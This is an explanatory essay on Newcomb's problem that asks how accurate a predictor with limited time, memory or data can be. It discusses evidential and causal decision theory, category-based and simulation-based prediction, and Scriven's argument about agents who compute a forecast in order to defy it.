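# Predictors with limited computing power in Newcomb's problem

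## What is Newcomb's problem, and what limits can a predictor have?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it doesn't know everything that affects the outcome. The physicist William Newcomb devised it around 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969.

An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, a predictor forecasts the choice. It puts the million in the opaque box if it forecasts one-boxing and leaves that box empty if it forecasts two-boxing. The agent knows these rules and knows that the predictor is usually right, but it doesn't know the forecast.

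| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Most writing on Newcomb's problem is about what the agent should do, and assumes the predictor is accurate. But a physical predictor needs time, storage and information to make a prediction. How accurate can it be when these are limited, and what changes when the agent has more of them than the predictor?

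### The case for each choice

Nozick gave two conflicting arguments. The first is that, going by the predictor's record, nearly everyone who one-boxes leaves with $1,000,000 and nearly everyone who two-boxes leaves with $1,000, so an agent that wants money should one-box. The second is that the million is already there or it isn't, and nothing the agent does now can change that, so two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either column of the table. Two-boxing therefore dominates one-boxing, which in decision theory means that it does better in every possible state of the world.

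Nozick found that almost everyone thought the answer was obvious, but that people split almost evenly over which answer it was. He favoured taking both boxes. Newcomb himself would have taken only the one box, according to *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010). Benford is a physicist who worked with Newcomb.

Dominance can't settle the matter without some restriction. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, adapt an example in which an extortionist asks a driver for $10 and will smash her windshield if she refuses. Suppose the windshield ends up whole: she is $10 better off for not having paid. Suppose it ends up broken: again she is $10 better off. And yet she should obviously pay, because paying is what keeps the windshield whole. Two-boxers therefore rely on a narrower principle, which applies only when the agent knows that its act has no influence on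 the states in question. The contents of the opaque box meet that condition and the windshield doesn't. (Spencer and Wells go on to reject even the narrower principle. They still favour two-boxing, on other grounds.)

*What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) retells an example of Nozick's that shows why the predictor's record may not persuade a two-boxer. Joe knows that his father is either Stu or Tom. Stu died of an inheritable disease that is genetically linked to a taste for academic life, and Tom didn't. Joe would rather be an academic, but a career in athletics would be better news about his parentage. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose athletics for that reason, since no career can change who Joe's father is. To a two-boxer, giving up the $1,000 looks like the same mistake. One-boxers answer that they are the ones who end up rich, and the usual reply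 is that Newcomb's problem happens to reward irrational people.

### EDT and CDT

Each argument has grown into a general theory. Evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the act whose performance would be the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theory (CDT) picks the act whose effects the agent expects to be best. Write u(a, s) for the payoff of act a in state s, where the states are things that the act can't influence, such as the contents of the box. Then the two theories score an act as follows:

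EDT: V(a) = sum over s of P(s given a) × u(a, s)

CDT: U(a) = sum over s of P(s) × u(a, s)

EDT and CDT differ only in the phrase "given a", which EDT includes so that the act counts as evidence about the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the main versions of CDT. Some use the probability that a state would obtain if the agent did a, and others use the probabilities of complete hypotheses about what depends causally on what, but they agree on Newcomb's problem. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) states the contrast between EDT and CDT in the language of causal inference. EDT uses the average payoff among agents who in fact do a, while CDT uses the average payoff if an outside intervention set the act to a.

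Now let M be the large prize and K the small one, and let R be the predictor's accuracy, meaning the probability that the forecast is right given the act, the same for both acts. An EDT agent computes:

V(one box) = R × M

V(both boxes) = (1 − R) × (M + K) + R × K = K + (1 − R) × M

With the usual payoffs and R = 0.9 this gives $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. In general EDT one-boxes when R × M is greater than K + (1 − R) × M. Moving the terms in R to one side gives 2RM > M + K, and so

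R > (M + K) / 2M.

A CDT agent has some probability p that the million is in the box, and it uses the same p for both acts:

U(one box) = p × M

U(both boxes) = p × (M + K) + (1 − p) × K = p × M + K

Two-boxing comes out ahead by exactly K, whatever p is and however good the predictor.

Wolpert and Benford think one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. In the one-boxer's game, the predictor fixes how the forecast depends on the choice, and the agent only sets how likely it is to one-box. In the two-boxer's game, the predictor fixes the chance of each forecast, and the agent chooses independently of the forecast. The two games are incompatible. For example, if an agent can two-box three times in four whatever the forecast, no predictor of that agent can be perfect. The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, objects that the second game removes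 the predictor's skill, which is what makes the problem interesting. Forecast and choice can be correlated without either causing the other, and CDT needs only the absence of causation. That objection seems right, but Wolpert and Benford's example usefully shows that a predictor's accuracy always depends on the agent as well as the predictor.

### How little accuracy is enough

For the usual payoffs, the threshold is 1,001,000 / 2,000,000, or 0.5005. If M is only ten times K, it rises to 0.55. So the two theories can disagree even when the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

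Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gave a slightly more general form of this result. He let the accuracy differ between the two acts and showed that only the average matters. It must exceed the same threshold as above, (1 + r)/2, where r is K/M. Lewis also argued that the forecast can come before, during or after the choice, provided the agent can't affect it. Another person facing the same choice can serve as the predictor if the two are similar enough. Lewis used this to connect Newcomb's problem to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two isolated people each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does.

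Nozick supposed that the puzzle needs a nearly certain predictor, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes if its accuracy were 0.6. Neal thinks many people would still take one. Both are guesses about what people would do, and neither changes the arithmetic by which an agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) takes one box at 0.6.

A limited predictor can be right most of the time and still have no skill. Suppose 90 per cent of agents one-box, and a predictor always forecasts one-boxing. It is right 90 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent of its forecasts of one-boxing come true. But it is right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer, so Lewis's average is 0.5, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. As Schmidtz and Wright note, the philosopher Isaac Levi saw in 1975 that the probability of the choice given the forecast can differ from the probability of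 the forecast given the choice. The threshold concerns the probability of the forecast given the choice.

### The agent as a program

How much a predictor can find out depends on the kind of agent it is predicting. Most of the theory relevant to limited predictors treats the agent as a program, meaning a finite text of instructions that takes a description of the situation as input, runs for some number of steps, and outputs either "one box" or "both boxes". If the program has no source of randomness, the text and the input together determine the output. (For agents that randomise, Nozick's rule was that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that they will randomise.) The choice is then a mathematical fact, like the thousandth digit of pi, and a predictor with the source code has in principle all the information it needs to work it out, even if nobody has done so yet.

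When the agent is viewed as a program, the predictor and the agent both compute that program's output, and the predictor does so first. *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on the online research forum Alignment Forum, describes a family of "logical" decision theories built on this observation. An agent following one of these theories decides as though it were choosing the output of its own algorithm. It one-boxes because both the prediction and its action depend on that output.

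Even if an agent's choice is predictable in principle, a predictor may have too little time to predict it. One of Neal's conditions for a proper Newcomb problem is that the agent gets ample time to deliberate, with pen and paper, after the predictor has filled the boxes. The rules don't guarantee the predictor as much time, so it may have one second to forecast a choice that the agent has a week to make.

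### Three ways to predict, and what they use up

A predictor can use statistics about similar agents. It sorts the agent into a category and forecasts the choice that agents in that category have made more often, perhaps with some randomising to even out its accuracy. It needs data on past choices, but not the agent's source code or any idea of how the agent thinks. Narrow categories predict better than broad ones, but every further yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of possible categories, and each category needs enough past cases to base a forecast on. Neal's paper describes in detail how such a predictor could work with present-day means.

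Lewis regarded simulation as the best example of a predictive process. The predictor makes a replica of the agent, puts it in a replica of the predicament, and watches what it does. The replica might be a flesh-and-blood duplicate or "a pattern of bits in a computer". If the agent is a program, the predictor can run it. This usually takes somewhat more steps than the agent itself takes, and enough memory to hold the agent's code and everything the agent writes down as it runs. If the predictor runs out of steps before the program stops, it learns only that the program hadn't answered yet. It can then use a cruder replica that runs faster. Because the accuracy threshold is so low, a crude replica may be enough, and Lewis accepted even a "very imperfect and very unreliable replica".

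The remaining method is proof, in which the predictor reads the source code and looks for a formal proof that the program outputs one answer or the other. Suppose a program counts to a trillion, ignores the result and then outputs "one box". A simulator has to run all trillion steps, but a short proof can establish that the loop ends and that the next line outputs "one box". For a program whose answer depends on the last digit of a complicated calculation, there may be no proof much shorter than a full record of the run. Even where a short proof exists, the predictor must find it. There are 2^L strings of L bits, so a predictor that checks every candidate of up to 1,000 bits will never finish. Proof length is therefore a separate limit from the number of steps the predictor can run, and searching for a proof also uses up steps.

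The length of the predictor's own program also matters, whichever method it uses. A predictor could store a list of agents with the right answer next to each name. Looking up an answer is quick, but the list takes at least one bit per agent, plus whatever the predictor needs to recognise them. A general simulator is a shorter program but takes longer to run. "Limited computing power" therefore covers several different limits. A predictor can have time for many steps but little memory, or have the agent's entire code but no time to run it, and these differences greatly affect what it can know.

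### One agent, or every agent

The claim that a predictor can foresee an agent's choice has two readings, and it's easy to slide from one to the other.

On the weak reading, the question is whether some predictor is right about a given agent. The answer is trivially yes for every agent, because if one tiny program always prints "one box" and another always prints "both boxes", one of them must be right. Neither program needs data, simulation or proof, though possibly nobody can tell which one is right.

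On the strong reading, the predictor is fixed first and must be right about every agent in some class. This is much harder, and how hard depends on the class. For a thousand known agents, the predictor can use a list of their choices. For all programs of up to a million bits, the list would be far too long, so the predictor has to work something out about each agent as it comes. If the class is wide enough, no predictor can be right about every agent. Wolpert and Benford cite a proof that any given prediction algorithm must fail on at least one prediction task. They add that this doesn't by itself resolve Newcomb's problem. Even if each predictor fails on some task, it doesn't follow that they all fail on the same one, or that the predictor facing a particular agent fails on that agent.

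The accuracy R does not fit either reading well, because it is an average over a class of agents. A predictor that is wrong about one agent in a hundred is still far above the threshold of 0.5005, so a proof that it must fail somewhere is no objection to it. But the agent wants to know whether it is the one in the hundred. Neal points out that if the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, an agent may suspect that some unusual trait puts it among the other 10 per cent, and that this is harder to believe at 99.99 per cent. An agent that can compute far more than any in the predictor's record has such a trait.

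## How well can a predictor do without running a copy of the agent?

Arif Ahmed, a defender of evidential decision theory (EDT), has written that no real person has ever faced or will ever face Newcomb's problem. Neal quotes him and disagrees. EDT and causal decision theory (CDT) recommend different choices once the predictor's accuracy is a little above 0.5005. Neal thinks a rich and unscrupulous person could build a predictor that good today, just by counting what similar people have chosen.

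### Predicting from categories

Neal's participants, the people who face the boxes, first pass through an examination room. There the predictor notes a few facts about each person, such as whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres. Four yes-or-no facts give sixteen categories. The facts don't have to influence the choice. Height probably doesn't, but shorter people are more likely to be women, and women may choose differently from men on average.

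Three numbers matter for each category. Write w for the category's share of the population, q for the fraction of its members who one-box, and p for the probability with which the predictor forecasts one-boxing when it meets a member. The predictor has to measure w and q, but it can set p as it likes. Its accuracy on the two kinds of participant is then

accuracy on one-boxers = (sum of p × q × w) / (sum of q × w)

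accuracy on two-boxers = (sum of (1 − p) × (1 − q) × w) / (sum of (1 − q) × w)

where each sum runs over all the categories.

The obvious policy is to forecast whatever most members of the agent's category do. Suppose category A holds 80 per cent of the population and 5 per cent of its members one-box, while category B holds the other 20 per cent and 55 per cent of its members one-box. Then one-boxers make up 4 + 11 = 15 per cent of the population. The policy forecasts two-boxing in A and one-boxing in B, so it correctly predicts 11 of every 15 one-boxers (73 per cent) and 76 of every 85 two-boxers (89 per cent).

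Neal wants a single accuracy R that holds for both choices, which requires the predictor to randomise. In the example, it does best by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in B and for a randomly chosen 13.9 per cent of the people in A. It then misjudges more two-boxers and fewer one-boxers, and its accuracy is 0.770 on both.

Sometimes the predictor does best by forecasting the rarer choice. Suppose that a tenth of the population falls in a category where 40 per cent one-box, and that nobody outside it one-boxes. The highest accuracy the predictor can achieve for one-boxers and two-boxers alike is 0.9412, which it gets by forecasting one-boxing for 94.12 per cent of that category. Three in five of its one-boxing forecasts are wrong, but it fills the box for 94 per cent of one-boxers and only 6 per cent of two-boxers, which are the figures EDT uses.

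The maximum R depends on how much the categories differ. If everyone within a category made the same choice, R would be 1. If the same fraction one-boxed in every category, R could not exceed 0.5, whatever the predictor did with p. Nobody has run the scheme, so the actual figure is unknown. Neal is almost certain that it would be substantially above 0.5005, since groups of people differ in nearly everything else, and that seems right.

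The main difficulty is the amount of data needed. With 20 attributes there are over a million categories, and the predictor would need to watch hundreds of millions of people to estimate the rate of one-boxing in each category by counting. Neal avoids this with a statistical model in which attributes interact only in pairs. It has 231 parameters, while a full table would have about two million. Because the model will be wrong in places, the predictor uses it only to sort people into a few groups by their estimated chance of one-boxing. It then makes a fresh count of how often people in each group actually one-box, and this count is valid even if the model is poor.

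Gathering data for the predictor also involves a circularity. People's answers to a hypothetical question are a bad guide to what they would do with real money, so the predictor has to observe people who believe they are facing a predictor of accuracy R, before any such predictor exists. Neal proposes fraud, such as bribing some people to say that they took part earlier and that the predictor foresaw their choices. If the resulting data don't support R, the experimenter tries again with a lower figure and new people, who may behave differently because they heard a different figure. In principle, R could keep falling to 0.5, since people who hear 0.7 might be predictable only at 0.65, people who hear 0.65 only at 0.6, and so on. Neal expects it to settle well before that, because a less accurate predictor may tempt more people to two-box but gives them no obvious reason to become harder to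 predict.

### When a participant can work out what is in the box

R is an average over the population. EDT's calculation applies to an individual participant only if nothing that person knows changes the probability that the forecast is right, given their choice. Neal requires this of any genuine Newcomb problem, and it's much harder to meet than the accuracy threshold.

He illustrates it with a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, who favour one-boxing. An oracle named Cassandra, who is right 99 per cent of the time, asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty and goes home with $1,000. Neal points out that she chose well, though the story seems to make fun of her. She knew what Cassandra had asked and that philosophy students overwhelmingly two-box, so she could infer before touching the opaque box that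 it was empty and that leaving the $1,000 behind wouldn't help.

The same thing happens whenever a participant knows the categories, which one she is in, and the predictor's p for it. The probability that the million is there is then p whichever choice she makes, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. The predictor's record is no longer evidence about her, although it is just as accurate over the population as before.

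The problem returns if she doesn't know which category she is in. For example, she might not know her exact brain volume, or which variant of some gene she carries. Then even if she knows every w, q and p, she has to average over the categories, which gives the pair of formulas above and therefore R.

Between these extremes, the answer depends on what she believed beforehand. Neal works through a case with two categories and R = 0.7, in which the participant knows her category and its size but has no idea how its members choose. If the categories are equally large, she should still think the forecast is right with probability 0.7. If they hold 80 and 20 per cent of the population, the probability is 0.717 for someone in the larger category and 0.631 for someone in the smaller, because the predictor's overall record depends less on how it does with a minority.

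His most lopsided example is a participant in the small category who thinks that people in the large one mostly two-box. The predictor must be finding its one-boxers somewhere, probably in her category, so her box is probably full whatever she does. The forecast is right with probability 0.769 if she one-boxes, but only 0.287 if she two-boxes. These accuracies fall far short of Neal's condition, but EDT still recommends one-boxing because their average, 0.528, is above the threshold. One-boxing is worth $769,000 to her and two-boxing $714,000. The conflict between EDT and CDT therefore seems to persist even when participants know more than Neal's condition allows.

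Participants also know things about themselves that the predictor doesn't. A participant may get a headache while deliberating, or think of an argument for two-boxing that seems clever and unusual. Such a fact makes no difference if she has no reason to connect it with being easy or hard to predict, but it can matter if she knows that it puts her in a minority. In one of Neal's examples, a private trait shared by 20 per cent of people lowers the figure from 0.7 to 0.562. The predictor can protect itself by keeping its categories secret, or by making them so narrow that apparently odd traits are common within them.

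The predictor has less protection against a participant who repeats its research. Neal grants that someone could estimate q for every category, as the predictor did, but thinks few people have much idea of its value. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker recalled that when he first met the problem, he thought nearly everyone would obviously take both boxes, so a predictor could be right 90 per cent of the time by always predicting that, but he was mistaken about what people do. An agent with more data and computing time than its predictor can avoid that mistake and sometimes work out the predictor's forecast.

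### Predictors that people have actually built

The closest thing to a test on Newcomb's problem itself is an experiment that Shafir and Tversky reported in 1992 and that Neal examines in some detail. Forty people answered several dozen questions about Prisoner's Dilemma games on a computer. They then read that a program from MIT had analysed their answers and predicted their choice in one last problem, in which one box held 20 points for certain and the other held either 250 points or nothing. The program's supposed record was that 92 per cent of one-boxers had found the 250 points, against 17 per cent of two-boxers. There was no program. Of the forty participants, 65 per cent took one box.

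Afterwards Shafir and Tversky looked for a simple rule that would have predicted the choices from the earlier answers, and found one that correctly classified 70 per cent of the one-boxers and 71 per cent of the two-boxers. Both rates are well above the threshold of 0.54 for prizes of 250 and 20 points. But they chose and scored the rule on the same forty people, and such a rule will usually do worse on new people. The stakes were also about a dollar, and the whole session took around 40 minutes, so the result is little evidence about how well a predictor would do with someone who thinks hard about a million.

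In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) describes a program he wrote that asked its user to press the G and H keys in any order and tried to predict each press. It guessed whichever key had more often followed the latest few presses, such as GGGH, when they had occurred before. This method alone was regularly right about 70 per cent of the time. A program that looked back four keys would need only sixteen pairs of counts, which is almost no memory. Aaronson's program could predict this well because people are bad at being random and because it saw the same person choose repeatedly, whereas a Newcomb predictor may see its participant choose only once.

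Brain scans allow limited prediction without such a history. In the 1970s Benjamin Libet recorded a build-up of electrical activity in the brain up to a second and a half before people flicked a finger. He didn't establish how often the build-up occurred without a movement, so it was unclear how well it could predict one. Soon and colleagues later used fMRI to predict which of two buttons a person would press. Aaronson reports that they were right about 60 per cent of the time, four or more seconds ahead. They left long delays between trials to make each press less useful for predicting the next. Aaronson would like to see the scanner compared directly with a program that uses only the earlier presses, which seems reasonable given how well his own program did.

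The scanner's 60 per cent accuracy is far above the 0.5005 threshold, but its timing is a problem. The participant is supposed to deliberate after the predictor has filled the box, and a signal four seconds before the button press may come after most of her deliberation. If the box's contents depend on that signal, her deliberation helps to cause them, and CDT's argument that nothing she thinks can affect them no longer holds. For this reason, Neal rejects a proposal to build the predictor on a brain signal that appears 350 to 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding.

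The button-pressers also had no particular reason to prefer one button. Nobody has shown that a scan taken on Monday can be used to predict how a person will settle a question she spends the rest of the week considering.

### Does near-perfect prediction need a copy?

Neal doubts that a predictor could ever reach an accuracy like 0.9999 by sorting people into categories. A person's choice may depend on whether she happens to remember something, or whether her pencil breaks halfway through a calculation. No earlier participant resembles her in that much detail, so the predictor has no statistics to use. He concludes that the predictor would have to simulate her thoughts and the room she sits in.

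In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson reaches a similar conclusion by a more general argument. He imagines someone facing the boxes who remembers a patronising counsellor from summer camp. She counts the letters in the camp's name, the counsellor's name and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. A predictor that foresaw this must have known about the counsellor. Since she could have tied her choice to any other memory, a reliable predictor must be able to predict everything else about her too. Aaronson calls this task "you-complete", after the computer science term "complete", which describes a problem whose solution would solve every other problem in its class. He defines anything that can do all that as another copy of her.

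A commenter called Wolfgang objected that the predictor only has to forecast the agent's choice of box, which might depend on a small part of her brain. Aaronson replied that, similarly, if you could tell whether any given program ever halts, you could also tell whether it ever enters a particular state. But this works by rewriting the program so that it halts exactly when it enters that state, and then asking whether the rewritten program halts. Likewise, the agent's choice reveals her memories only if she has in fact tied it to them. A predictor needs something like a copy of her to be right about every way she might decide, but it may need much less to be right about what she does decide, if her choice doesn't depend on such memories. Aaronson partly concedes this later in the thread, saying that the predictor needs to know only the things her choice might be sensitive to.

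If the agent is a program, a predictor can sometimes predict its choice perfectly without running a copy of it. For example, a short proof is enough to predict the output of a program that counts to a trillion and then outputs "one box", so the predictor doesn't need to run anything resembling the counting loop.

People may offer shortcuts too. Wolfgang's later suggestion was that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a person knew it and accepted it. Neal himself expects that much of a predictor's skill would come from judging which decision method a participant will use. If 9,999 in 10,000 people who accept a certain argument for one-boxing go on to one-box, then a single fact about a person does the work of a brain simulation. Real people probably aren't that consistent. But that's a fact about people, and it could have been otherwise. (Wolfgang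 added that once everyone accepts the argument, and the predictor therefore always fills the box, a participant does better to take both.)

The claim that near-perfect prediction needs a copy is plausible for human beings who deliberate at length, but it is unproved. It's also unclear whether anyone could make the copy. Aaronson thinks that a predictor needs, in principle, only slightly more computing power than the agent has. But he considers it an open scientific question whether anyone could extract the information from a living brain without destroying it, given that quantum mechanics forbids making exact copies of an unknown physical state. Neal guesses that a coarser scan would be good enough to predict most people but not some. These difficulties don't arise for a program on an ordinary digital computer, because a predictor can duplicate it exactly, give it the same inputs and run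 it on a faster machine. Neal sets that case aside because he thinks Newcomb's problem is about how humans should choose.

### Should the method of prediction change the choice?

Neal recommends taking both boxes if the predictor uses categories, and one box if it simulates the agent. He holds that both recommendations follow from CDT.

For the categories he begins with a simpler game, the impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. It fills every opaque box if most people in the population one-box, and none if most of them two-box. Participants know that the fraction of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R, and think the two equally likely. A participant who sees herself as typical then treats her own choice as a sample of one. If she one-boxes, the probability that one-boxers are the majority becomes

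0.5R / (0.5R + 0.5(1 − R)) = R.

With R = 0.8, EDT values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000, even though this predictor cannot tell people apart. The predictor that always forecasts one-boxing cannot either, but EDT takes both boxes against it because the agent already knows the forecast. In this case, her own choice is her evidence about the forecast.

The usual taunt against two-boxers, that one-boxers end up rich, fails in this game because either everyone's box is full or nobody's is, and in both cases the two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. Neal thinks the ordinary problem with categories has the same structure, but with more background causes. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The two groups differ in religion, diet, reading and perhaps in how they approach Newcomb's problem, and the predictor may be using church lists, library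 records or bowling scores. He says that a participant who knew exactly how all this linked her choice to the forecast would see that she should take both boxes, and that not knowing the details shouldn't change her mind.

Pollock (2010), in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem*, makes a similar argument with one cause instead of many. He holds that the standard arguments for both choices are incomplete until we consider how the predictor makes its prediction, and that doing so supports a form of CDT. In Neal's account of the paper, Pollock's predictor bases its prediction on a gene that inclines people towards one choice or the other. Suppose a participant can take a genetic test. She should take both boxes whether it shows the one-boxing variant, which means the million is there, or the two-boxing variant, which means it isn't. Pollock concludes that she should therefore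 take both without the test, and shouldn't pay $500 to have one.

Neal quotes Ahmed's reply that the participant faces different problems before and after the test. Her act is evidence of what is in the box only until she learns the contents from the test. So one act can be rational before the test and the other after it, and insisting that only the causal facts matter assumes that EDT is wrong.

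This position is consistent, but it has the odd consequence that an EDT agent should sometimes refuse the test even if it's free. Suppose that R is 0.9, that the two variants are equally common and that taking the test is no evidence about which one she has. Then she expects $900,000 if she one-boxes untested. If she takes the test, she knows that she'll two-box afterwards, and expects $501,000. A defender of EDT can accept that, but most people will probably count it against the theory.

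Pollock says that a rational, informed person would receive $501,000 on average. Neal objects that a two-boxer who expects this isn't in a Newcomb problem, where she should expect the opaque box to be empty. Pollock does consider a predictor that uses some deeper property, one that settles the choice even of people who deliberate rationally, but he says that such people aren't really choosing. This seems to avoid the problem, since if the property settles their choice, it does so whether or not a predictor uses it.

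How the predictor gets its information also determines whether an agent gains by committing to one-boxing in advance. In *The Newcomb problem*, Burgess (2004) argues that an agent should make this commitment before the predictor has the information it needs, because doing so can make the million more likely to be there, but should take both boxes afterwards. A commitment achieves nothing against a predictor that goes by birthplace and height, but it might help against one that interviews people about their views. An agent that can rewrite itself before the predictor reads its source code has a great deal to gain, provided that the rewritten code really does one-box, since a good enough predictor will also see any plan to switch back.

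Neal and Aaronson independently noticed that if the simulated replica is detailed enough to have the participant's thoughts, someone thinking in front of the boxes can't tell whether she is the participant or the replica. This table shows what the real participant receives in each case.

| | You're real, and the replica took one box | You're real, and the replica took both | You're the replica, and the real person will take one box | You're the replica, and the real person will take both |
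|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing is still better by $1,000 if you're real, but one-boxing is better by $1,000,000 if you're the replica, because the replica's choice causes the predictor to fill the box. With an even chance of being either, one-boxing's expected value under CDT is higher by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. One-boxing is better under CDT whenever the probability of being the replica exceeds about one in a thousand. It is also better under EDT.

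The argument works only if the replica is conscious, or at least if the agent can't rule out being the replica. Neal assumes that a good enough simulation is conscious, and says he would otherwise treat it like a prediction from categories. He also assumes that the replica cares how much money the real person gets. If it didn't, its choice would make no difference to anything it valued, and a CDT agent would again take both boxes.

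Functional decision theory, one of the "logical" decision theories, needs neither assumption. It distinguishes forecasts that depend on the same computation as the choice from forecasts that are merely correlated with the choice. A simulator runs the agent's algorithm, so the algorithm's output determines both the forecast and the choice. The agent should therefore one-box even if it knows that it is the real agent and that the replica isn't conscious. The gene in Pollock's story is only a common cause and doesn't run anyone's algorithm, so on this view it gives no reason to leave the $1,000.

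Prediction by category, which bases the forecast on the choices of earlier people, is harder to classify. If those people followed habits and hunches unrelated to how this agent reasons, the forecast is only correlated with the agent's choice, and the agent should take both boxes. But if enough of them worked through the same reasoning as the agent, its recommendation shaped the data, and the agent can't treat the forecast as independent of that reasoning. Most real populations presumably lie in between, and functional decision theory would need an account of how similar two pieces of reasoning must be to count as the same.

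The theories differ most clearly when the predictor finds a short proof that a program will output "one box". No replica exists, so the agent can't be one, and Neal's argument for one-boxing doesn't apply. CDT recommends taking both boxes, while functional decision theory recommends taking only one, because a correct proof about a program's output depends on that output just as a simulation does.

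## Can an agent falsify a prediction by computing it first?

If a predictor can forecast a choice by calculation, someone else can do the same calculation. The philosopher Michael Scriven thought this limited all prediction of human behaviour. He published his argument four years before Nozick published Newcomb's problem, but it applies to any predictor whose subject has computing power of her own.

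### Scriven's argument

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagines a person who values proving the predictor wrong more than the difference in value between her best and worst options. Scriven calls her contrapredictive and thinks the motive is common in cards, business, love and war.

An agent who wants to falsify a prediction could choose at random. With n options, that would leave the predictor one chance in n of being right. But she can do better if she has all the information the predictor has about her, and enough computing power to repeat its calculation before she must choose. She can then see which option the predictor forecast and pick another.

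Scriven's proof is by contradiction. Suppose the information correctly implies that the agent will choose a certain option. A rational predictor will draw this inference and forecast that option. She can draw it too, so she knows the forecast and chooses something else. The information therefore implies either a false forecast or none at all. Scriven concludes that her choice is unpredictable in principle, however much the predictor knows about her. He adds that the same is true of a computer, since the motive to defy a forecast is easy to program.

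Even if a predictor knows that an agent is contrary, it can't predict her correctly by working out a forecast and then reversing it. She copies the whole calculation, including the reversal, and does the opposite of the final forecast.

### Can both sides finish?

Lewis and Richardson gave a better reply in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966). They call Scriven's contrary person the avoider, and ask how much calculation the avoider and the predictor each have to do. (Lewis later derived the accuracy threshold for Newcomb's problem.)

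If the predictor fails only because it ran out of time, a faster predictor might have succeeded, and the avoider isn't unpredictable in principle. So Scriven's argument needs both a predictor and an avoider with enough calculating power to finish computing the prediction, since otherwise the avoider never learns the forecast. Scriven states this requirement for the avoider but not for the predictor, so he never asks whether both requirements can be met at once.

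The predictor is working out what the avoider will do, and she is working out what it will forecast, so the more either calculates, the more the other has to. Scriven assumes that there are amounts of calculation that would let both finish. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise. They find no reason to accept it, and think the conclusion it leads to is a good reason to reject it.

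They draw two diagrams, with the amount of calculation available to the avoider on the horizontal axis and the amount available to the predictor on the vertical axis. Each point is a possible contest between the two. In the diagram where the premise is true, both finish in an area at the upper right. In the diagram where it is false, only the predictor finishes at some points, only the avoider at others, and neither at the rest.

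Suppose the agent and the predictor are both programs, and simulating one step of another program takes two steps. This ignores the few extra steps needed to start up and give an answer. The predictor runs a copy of the agent and guesses "one box" if its budget runs out. The agent runs a copy of the predictor and does the opposite of the forecast, but takes both boxes if its budget runs out. Each copy would contain a copy of the other, and so on, until a budget runs out.

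| Predictor's budget | Agent's budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 steps | 1,000 steps | The agent runs out and takes both boxes. The predictor simulates all 1,000 of its steps, using 2,000 of its own, and is right. |
| 3,000 steps | 10,000 steps | The predictor runs out and guesses "one box". The agent copies all 3,000 of its steps, using 6,000 of its own, and takes both boxes. The predictor is wrong. |
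| 3,000 steps | 4,000 steps | Both run out. The predictor guesses "one box" and the agent takes both boxes. The predictor is wrong, but would have been right if its standard guess had been "both boxes". |

The agent and the predictor cannot both finish computing what the other will do, whatever their budgets. If the agent uses x steps and the predictor uses y, the predictor needs y to be at least 2x and the agent needs x to be at least 2y. Then y would have to be at least 4y, which is impossible. A shortcut may let one side finish sooner, but it cannot let both finish, because the agent would then have read a correct forecast and acted against it, which is a contradiction.

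Lewis and Richardson also explain why the premise is easy to miss. "Both can do enough calculation in principle" might mean that some possible predictor can finish against any given avoider, and some possible avoider can finish against any given predictor. It might also mean that a predictor and an avoider can both finish against each other. The first reading is true, but Scriven needs the second. They compare this to an arms race in which each of two countries may be able to build enough weapons to feel safe from the other's present arsenal, although no pair of arsenals would make both feel safe.

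Scriven could instead suppose that the avoider has no limit. She postpones her choice and calculates until she has either copied the forecast or found that the predictor can't finish. Lewis and Richardson agree that nobody could predict her, because she would always exceed the predictor's computing budget. But they deny that she is possible. If an avoider can be unlimited, so can a predictor, and the two might meet. If either of them finished, the other could eventually finish too, which would make the Compatibility Premise true. So if the premise is false, neither ever finishes, and the avoider must be capable of endless calculation. Lewis and Richardson accept only avoiders with some limit, however high.

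Newcomb's problem is less balanced than that contest, because the predictor has to fill the box by a deadline and the agent may keep deliberating afterwards. To repeat what this predictor did, the agent needs much more computation than the predictor had, but not an unlimited amount.

### The diagonal agent

Lewis and Richardson accept the part of Scriven's conclusion that says that for any possible predictor, there is some possible avoider it can't predict. They reject the stronger claim that a single avoider can defeat every possible predictor. Scriven compares his result to Gödel's theorem, which shows that each formal system of a certain kind has a formula it can't prove. But Scriven himself points out that Gödel didn't find a formula that no system can prove, so the comparison supports only the weaker claim.

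For programs, that weaker claim has a short proof. Take any predictor P that reads an agent's source code and always gives a forecast within T steps. Now write an agent D that works as follows:

1. D contains a copy of P's code, and reconstructs its own source code by a standard programming trick.
2. D runs P on that source code and waits for the forecast.
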